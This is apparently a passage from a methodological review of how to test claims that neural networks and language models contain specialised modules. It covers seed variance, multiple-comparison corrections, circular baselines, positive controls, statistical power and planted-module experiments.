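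Scores can vary more between training runs than the usual margin of error suggests, because that margin allows only for the choice of test questions. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, the scores varied about twice as much as the usual margin of ±3.4 percentage points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which tests language models trained with random rewards, counts training seeds as its sample because "200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds".

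To combine seeds, researchers can reduce each network to one number, such as its score minus the average of its own baseline draws. They add up these differences, then recalculate the total for every combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Six networks have 64 combinations. If all six differences are positive, only the observed total and its negative are that far from zero, so p is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five networks, the smallest possible p is 2/32, which is above 0.05. The test assumes that, without a real effect, a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative.

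A paper should report results for each architecture separately before combining them, because an average can hide a model that shows no effect. Models fine-tuned from the same base are not independent.

Many large models have only one public training run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* had this problem with one training stage of a public model. The only available comparison was between two runs of another training method. The paper calls using such a pair as the baseline a "borrowed-null error", so it reports the result without claiming that the stage had an effect beyond the usual variation between runs.

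### Many tests and many settings

If researchers test 20 arbitrary groups at the 0.05 level and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group passes is 64%. Two common corrections are Bonferroni, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the groups that pass. Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position times 0.05/m. The group with that p-value and all the groups before it pass.

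Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.031, with the other five above 0.2. Without a correction, five groups pass at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.005, so two pass. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the fourth p-value with 0.020 and the fifth with 0.025, so four pass. Bonferroni suits a claim that each named group is a module, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for groups worth studying further. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively related.

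A third method needs fewer draws. In each baseline draw, researchers calculate every group's score and keep only the highest. A real group passes if its score ranks high enough among these maximums, so 19 draws can be enough for any number of groups. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this method to set the threshold for finding active regions in their simulation. The groups' scores have to be on a comparable scale, or the most variable group will set the threshold for all the others.

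Researchers usually correct for multiple comparisons using only the tests they report. Trying four numbers of groups in each of five layers makes 20 analyses, and trying different thresholds and measures multiplies that number. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with such arbitrary choices. The more it changes, the easier it is to find a setting that gives a significant result by chance. Reporting a result for only one number of groups or one threshold, without explaining the choice, is a warning sign.

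An arbitrary division can pass if researchers choose the settings that give the real network its best score but don't do the same for each baseline draw. They can avoid this by choosing the best setting for every draw too, by fixing the settings in advance, or by choosing them on some networks and running the test on others. In each case, they should report the results for all the settings they tried, so that readers can see that a result is fragile if, for example, a partition beats its baseline with 7, 10 and 12 groups but not with 8.

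The choice of measure needs particular care because no correction can fix a measure that does not reflect the claim. Perplexity and accuracy led to opposite conclusions about the effect of removing random experts from gpt-oss-20b, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that the two measures worsened together in Mixtral. A measure that worked for one model may therefore be misleading for another.

### A baseline that almost any division would beat

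These precautions are of little use if the null hypothesis was implausible from the start. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) describes circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers test a new idea against a baseline that leaves out a known effect, and then mistake that effect for a discovery. Unlike a result based on noise, this kind of false discovery will replicate in new data.

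Rubinov demonstrates this with an artificial brain network and a "controllable core", a group of regions that a little stimulation can activate. The core scored 3.02. Random networks with the same number of connections at each node typically scored 2.72, which made the core look significant (p < 0.01). Random networks that also kept the known modules typically scored 3.00, and the core was no longer significant against them (p = 0.36). Rubinov found at least one analysis with this problem in 56% of the network neuroscience studies he examined.

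Trained networks are already known to have differences between layers, a few neurons with outsized effects, and correlations between neurons. A baseline without these features is easy to beat. But Rubinov's stricter baseline keeps the modules, so researchers cannot use it to show that modules exist.

Running arbitrary divisions through the complete test can show whether a baseline is too weak, since only about 5% of them should pass at the 0.05 level. Zhang and colleagues exposed the false positives in T5 this way, using random partitions. A second check is to group the neurons by a property that is not a function, such as the size of their weights. If those groups also pass, that property may explain the result for the proposed modules. An analysis can pass both checks and still be circular, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn.

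### What a report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state their baselines, uncertainty and the scope of their claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds agreement between random seeds and sensitivity to settings. For a claim about specialised modules, readers need to know:

- whether the claim concerns connections, function or human understanding, and whether it covers one network or a whole type of network
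- which data the researchers used to choose the groups, and which they used to test them
- how they calculated the test statistic, and which other measures they tried
- what the baseline keeps and what it removes
- whether they repeated the whole search in every draw, with the same settings and the same rules for discarding results
- how many draws they made, and how many scored at least as well as the real division
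- the average and spread of the baseline scores, along with the effect size and p-value
- how many networks they trained independently, the result for each one, and which networks they left out
- every number of groups, threshold and layer they tried, with the results and the correction for multiple tests
- how often arbitrary divisions passed the same test
- which other explanations the baseline could not rule out

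## Checking that a test can find modules that exist

A network can fail a test because it has no modules, or because the test cannot detect the ones it has. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run the same test on a network with known modules, as a positive control. They also need a negative control, a network without such modules, to measure the test's false positive rate.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses both in a different field, testing whether language models can report changes to their own activations. A model trained to report such changes did so in all 100 trials with a change and in none of the 100 trials without one. If another model fails the same test, the procedure is therefore unlikely to be at fault.

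### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the claimed structure is present. Suppose that baseline scores follow a normal distribution, and that real modules raise the average score by d standard deviations without changing the spread. With many baseline draws, the power at the 0.05 level is

Φ(d − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, 1.645 becomes 2.807.

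| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of passing a single test | Chance of passing as one of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 21% |
| 3 | 91% | 58% |
| 4 | 99% | 88% |

A test will miss a real module with an effect of two standard deviations nearly four times out of five if the module is one of 20 groups tested. Researchers rarely know the true effect, so they have to plant modules of known strength and count how often the test detects them.

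### Two planted modules

Densely connecting groups of neurons is not always enough to plant modules, because the groups may not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied this with small networks of two recurrent modules each. In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons with all possible connections among them. Only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections from each module to the other were present.

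Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even.

The fraction p determines the modularity score Q. Connections inside the modules make up 1/(1 + p) of the total, and half of all connections would be inside them by chance, so

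Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when all cross-connections exist and approaches 0.5 as their number falls to zero. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 connections in each direction.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- For probing, they froze the network and trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity.
- For ablation, they trained one classifier on the activity of both modules, then masked one module and measured the loss of accuracy on each digit.
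- For correlation, they measured how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

They rescaled each measure so that 0 means no relationship between a module and a digit and 1 means a perfect one. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two modules' values, so it reaches 1 only if each module specialises completely in a different digit. For example, suppose each module's activity identifies its own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled scores are then 0.94 and 0.50, and the network's specialisation is 0.44.

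All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and they rose steeply only as Q neared its maximum of 0.5. In their 2021 experiments with 100-neuron modules, Béna and Goodman had found that two of three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49.

Because each module received only its own digit, even an untrained module would probably carry more information about that digit than about the other. The design therefore favoured specialisation, so finding only weak specialisation is good evidence that structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation. However, the measures mostly reflect what information a module contains, which may differ from what the network uses. Even the ablation measure depends on a newly trained classifier. Masking a module while keeping the original output weights would show more directly what it contributes to the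 task.

A network with planted dense groups is a suitable positive control for a structural test, but it is suitable for a functional test only if researchers have separately confirmed that the groups do different jobs.

### When specialisation appeared

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the network and its architecture. The modules specialised only when their inputs were reasonably independent. When the two digits were often the same, knowing one revealed a lot about the other, and the modules did not specialise. They specialised more when the two inputs were letters drawn from separate sets.

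Scarce resources also increased specialisation. The number of cross-connections mattered most when each module received only its own digit, while the number of neurons mattered most when both modules received both digits. In the second case, the modules specialised when they were too small to recognise both digits. Sharing an output layer increased specialisation, as did passing the modules' activity through a bottleneck of five neurons before the output.

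When the modules had separate output layers, the network used the more confident module's answer. One module often ended up making all the decisions, for which it needed information about both digits, while the other supplied context. The networks therefore scored low on specialisation, although Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably also a division of labour. A measure designed for one kind of specialisation can miss another.

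A test that examines only the final time step could also miss specialisation that existed earlier. In networks with many cross-connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy inputs it kept falling, and when the digits appeared at different times, it followed their appearance.

These were small networks with two modules fixed in advance, and Q was the only measure of structure, so the experiments cannot show how often large models have structure without specialisation.

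### Tasks that should produce modules

Another approach is to choose a task that should lead a network to form modules. Filan and colleagues placed two narrowed images side by side to make a single "halves" image. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, and the network had to identify it. In the other, the classes were random, and the network had to add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. Adding should favour separate groups of neurons for the two halves, because the network has to recognise both images before it can add their numbers.

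The table gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, with the average for their shuffles in brackets.

| Images | Same class | Classes added |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unpruned | 10.04 (10.10) | 9.87 (10.31) |
| MNIST, pruned | 8.92 (9.04) | 8.46 (9.18) |
| Fashion-MNIST, unpruned | 9.78 (9.92) | 9.88 (10.25) |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.45 (8.80) | 8.64 (9.05) |

The networks that added classes had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles in all 20 cases, compared with 13 of 20 cases for the same-class networks. The networks that added classes were therefore more clusterable relative to their shuffles. In absolute terms, adding lowered the n-cut for MNIST but raised it for Fashion-MNIST.

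Ordinary networks trained on single MNIST images also beat all their shuffles, so the pass rate alone is weak evidence about the two halves. The size of the gap is more informative. For unpruned MNIST networks, the gap was 0.14 with single images, 0.06 with same-class pairs and 0.44 with added pairs.

Convolutional networks received the two images in separate input channels instead. Only 4 of 20 cases passed when the classes had to be added, and none of 20 passed when the classes were the same. The convolutional networks may not have formed separate modules, or the test may have missed them. The graph for these networks omits the input layer, where the two images are still separate.

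A similar problem affects a dataset that mixed digits with images of vertical lines. Filan and colleagues expected different parts of the network to handle the two kinds of image, giving a lower n-cut than either kind alone. The n-cuts for two mixtures were 7.96 and 8.26, both between the 7.36 for lines alone and the 8.88 for digits alone. Nobody knew whether the networks contained separate parts for the two kinds of image, so we can't tell from the result whether the test or the expectation was wrong.

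### Building clusterability into the weights

Filan and colleagues also tried directly to make networks clusterable. One method adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering. If the k-th smallest eigenvalue is low, the network divides easily into k groups. In the earlier eight-neuron example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, the same as the n-cut, and both would be zero if no weight connected the two modules.

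Training can reduce this penalty because each eigenvalue has a gradient that depends on its eigenvector. Before calculating the penalty, the method gives every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias the same overall size and adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by rescaling neurons without changing what the network computes.

Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small networks trained on shrunken MNIST images, with ten networks in each condition.

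| Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut but lowered the shuffled networks' n-cut even more, so the networks usually failed the test. With pruning, seven passed, but accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points. The penalty encourages division into two, three or four groups, while the test used 12. A test with four groups might have detected more of the induced structure.

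The other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of c tags, multiplies weights between differently tagged neurons by β, and multiplies weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). This keeps the average size of the weights the same. With ten tags of equal size, the share of weight inside the tagged groups at the start is

0.1 + 0.9(1 − β)

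Filan and colleagues used β = 0.6 for fully connected networks, which puts 46% of the weight inside groups, and β = 0.8 for convolutional networks, which puts only 28% inside. Training then continued as usual, with no loss of accuracy. The table shows the MNIST results, with the shuffled average in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary start | Clusterable start | Clusterable networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
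| Fully connected | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.72 (10.07) | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, pruned | 8.88 (9.18) | 5.75 (9.20) | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | 10.69 (10.67) | 10.53 (10.66) | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 (10.03) | 10.15 (10.00) | 0 of 5 |

In fully connected networks, the method produced much larger gaps than ordinary training. All ten unpruned small convolutional networks, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, scored better than their shuffled versions, although Filan and colleagues conclude that the method failed in convolutional networks. The difference was only about 1% and disappeared after pruning. None of the larger VGG networks passed, before or after pruning.

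The weaker planting may account for some of this difference between architectures. Training may also have erased the groups, or spectral clustering may have failed to find them. Calculating the n-cut of the original tags after training could distinguish the last two explanations. If the tags still have a low n-cut but spectral clustering returns a partition with a higher one, the clustering failed to find the groups.

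### Inducing modules and changing them

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* also checks what the modules do. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train small networks to move an agent through grid worlds. In one task the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys, and in the others it has to avoid moving obstacles in two or three dimensions.

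To induce modules, the method gives each neuron a position and adds a penalty for long connections:

λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances range from 1 to 1.41, and a small weight is penalised about nine times as much on the longest connection as on the shortest. During training, the algorithm also swaps neurons' positions to shorten important connections. As λ increased, the networks separated into modules for movement along different axes. In the game Pong, the paddle moves along only one axis, and a single module appeared, so Pong is a useful negative control for the idea that the penalty always splits a network.

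Standard community detection did not recover these modules well. The Louvain algorithm split them between layers, as described earlier, and also had trouble with input neurons because each one feeds many neurons in the next layer. Louvain could raise Q by grouping those neurons together, even though the group covered only one set of weights. In the key task, both movement modules also needed the input that identified the correct key.

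The modified algorithm responded better to the penalty. In the key task, the agreement between its groups and groups based on activations rose from 0.22 at the weakest penalty to 0.70 at the second strongest. With standard Louvain, agreement stayed between 0.14 and 0.21 at every strength. Neither set of scores can be used to calculate a test's power without shuffled networks for comparison.

To check a module's function, the researchers set all its parameters to −50 and recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. The table shows the percentage of moves along each axis for one network in the three-dimensional task.

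| Module disabled | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or backward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 77 |
| Module 0 | 40.7 | 52.9 | 6.3 | 40 |
| Module 1 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 71.2 | 45 |
| Module 2 | 6.0 | 22.9 | 71.1 | 53 |

Each intervention suppressed movement along a different axis, which supports the claim that the modules have separate functions. But disabling module 2 also nearly halved the share of left and right moves, so the separation was incomplete. In a key-task network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut vertical moves from 50% to 5%, while disabling the other cut horizontal moves only from 50% to 28%.

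A matched baseline would strengthen this evidence. If a module includes the output neurons for an axis, giving those neurons large negative weights could suppress the corresponding moves regardless of what the rest of the module does. Researchers could repeat the intervention on random groups of neurons that include the same output neurons, or leave the output weights unchanged.

### Language models with known modules

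Researchers can create networks with a known internal structure by compiling a program into the weights or by enforcing the structure during training, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains. The hard-coded Tracr circuits that Shi and colleagues tested were compiled. Recent language models are larger positive controls, but their modules are less precisely defined.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters so that its experts would form usable groups. For each document, the router chooses a pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. Each token uses 8 of the 127 experts available to the router, so with a pool of 8, every token in the document uses the same experts. With a pool of 127, the choice is unrestricted, as in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The pool size varied randomly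 during training.

The researchers also released an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data as EMO. When they kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and 10 in the ordinary model. With 12.5% of the experts, it fell by about 3 and 15 points. When they chose the experts at random, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as they kept fewer. Clusters of tokens with similar routing corresponded to topics such as health or US politics in EMO, and to categories such as prepositions in the ordinary model.

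Comparing EMO with the ordinary model would be useful for checking tests of topic specialisation, such as shuffling topic labels among whole documents. A sensitive test should find a much stronger effect in EMO. The ordinary model is a negative control only for strong topic groups, because its experts specialise in other ways. EMO also has no known correct matching of topics to experts, because its training used document boundaries and never assigned topics to particular experts.

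In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) assigned intended roles to modules more directly. They divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts modelled on brain networks, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning, and trained them to specialise. They reported that removing the relevant experts greatly reduced performance on the corresponding reasoning tasks.

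The researchers then used localisers to find the 1% of units that responded most selectively to each function. The language localiser mostly found units in the language expert, and a localiser for demanding cognitive tasks mostly found units in the logic expert. But the localiser for reasoning about other people's minds failed to pick out the social expert. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* attributes this to the localiser's small dataset. If that is correct, a similar failure in an ordinary language model would be poor evidence that the model has no social module.

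### Positive controls have to match the test

A positive control supports only the part of the analysis that it tests. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, looked for six families of experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They removed each family and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen experts. Under their strictest rule, only the family for Arabic was modular.

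As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The overlap between experts for different languages was 0.60, compared with 0.19 between languages and tasks. This shows that the routing analysis can detect such structure. However, the verdict on Command A+ depended on ablations, which this result does not include. The Arabic family is a better check on the ablations, though only for languages. They also note that they had no negative control.

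Some of the tests had little power. Removing the code experts did not change the model's score on 60 programming problems, although it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems. Even if the model had solved all 60 before the removal, finding no new failures would rule out only a drop in the score of more than about 5%, at 95% confidence.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared academic subjects with languages and computer code in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. For each neuron, they divided its average activation in one domain by its total across four domains. None of the 939,008 neurons in three models had a share above 60% for any subject. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the 2% most selective for a language or for code greatly damaged predictions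 in that domain and hardly affected the others.

The result for languages shows that the selectivity measure can find specialised neurons. It is weaker evidence that the ablations can detect modules for subjects, because Armstrong and colleagues tested subjects by the accuracy of answers and languages by the prediction of text. They describe the damage across subjects as flat, but removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 0.121 to 0.181 on that subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 on others. If these figures are proportions of all questions, the difference is too large to dismiss without a test. The evidence rules out subject modules as distinct as the language modules, but not weaker ones.

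### Drawing a power curve

A power curve shows how often a test succeeds as planted modules become weaker. For a structural test, researchers can make one without training any new networks:

1. Take the weights of a trained network, choose groups of neurons, and rearrange the weights within each layer so that the largest ones connect neurons in the same group.
2. Shuffle a growing share of the weights in each layer, which gradually destroys the groups. A complete shuffle leaves no planted structure.
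3. Make many networks at each strength and run the full test on each, including the search for a partition and all the baseline draws.
4. Record the percentage that pass, and measure how closely the partitions match the planted groups.

About 5% of fully shuffled networks should pass at the 0.05 level. A failed test stops being good evidence against modules at the strength where the pass rate falls below, say, 80%.

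Suppose the test finds 80% of planted partitions that keep 20% of their weight inside groups, but only 15% of those that keep 12% inside. If it then finds no modules in a network, that is fairly good evidence against modules at the 20% level but almost no evidence against modules at the 12% level. Estimating these detection rates takes many networks at each level. If the test finds the planted partition in all five networks at one level, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

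A functional test needs a different curve, because rearranged weights do not perform a task. Researchers could train networks like those of Béna and Goodman with increasing numbers of cross-connections and confirm the modules' functions at each point. For mixture-of-experts models, they could train versions of EMO with increasingly large pools, although this would take far more computing power.

### Planted modules may be easier to find

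Planted modules are often equal in size, separate and aligned with individual neurons. Natural ones may overlap, vary in size or lie along directions that mix many neurons, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues. A test with high power for planted modules could therefore still miss most natural ones.

The way researchers plant modules can also make a test look more powerful than it is. For example, a penalty that removes connections between groups creates the isolation that some tests measure. It may also change the weight values or leave small disconnected groups, which make the n-cut misleading. Using several planting methods, including some the test was not designed for, would show how much its power depends on the method. Planted modules should resemble the suspected natural ones in size and overlap, and their effects should be no larger than those the researchers hope to detect.
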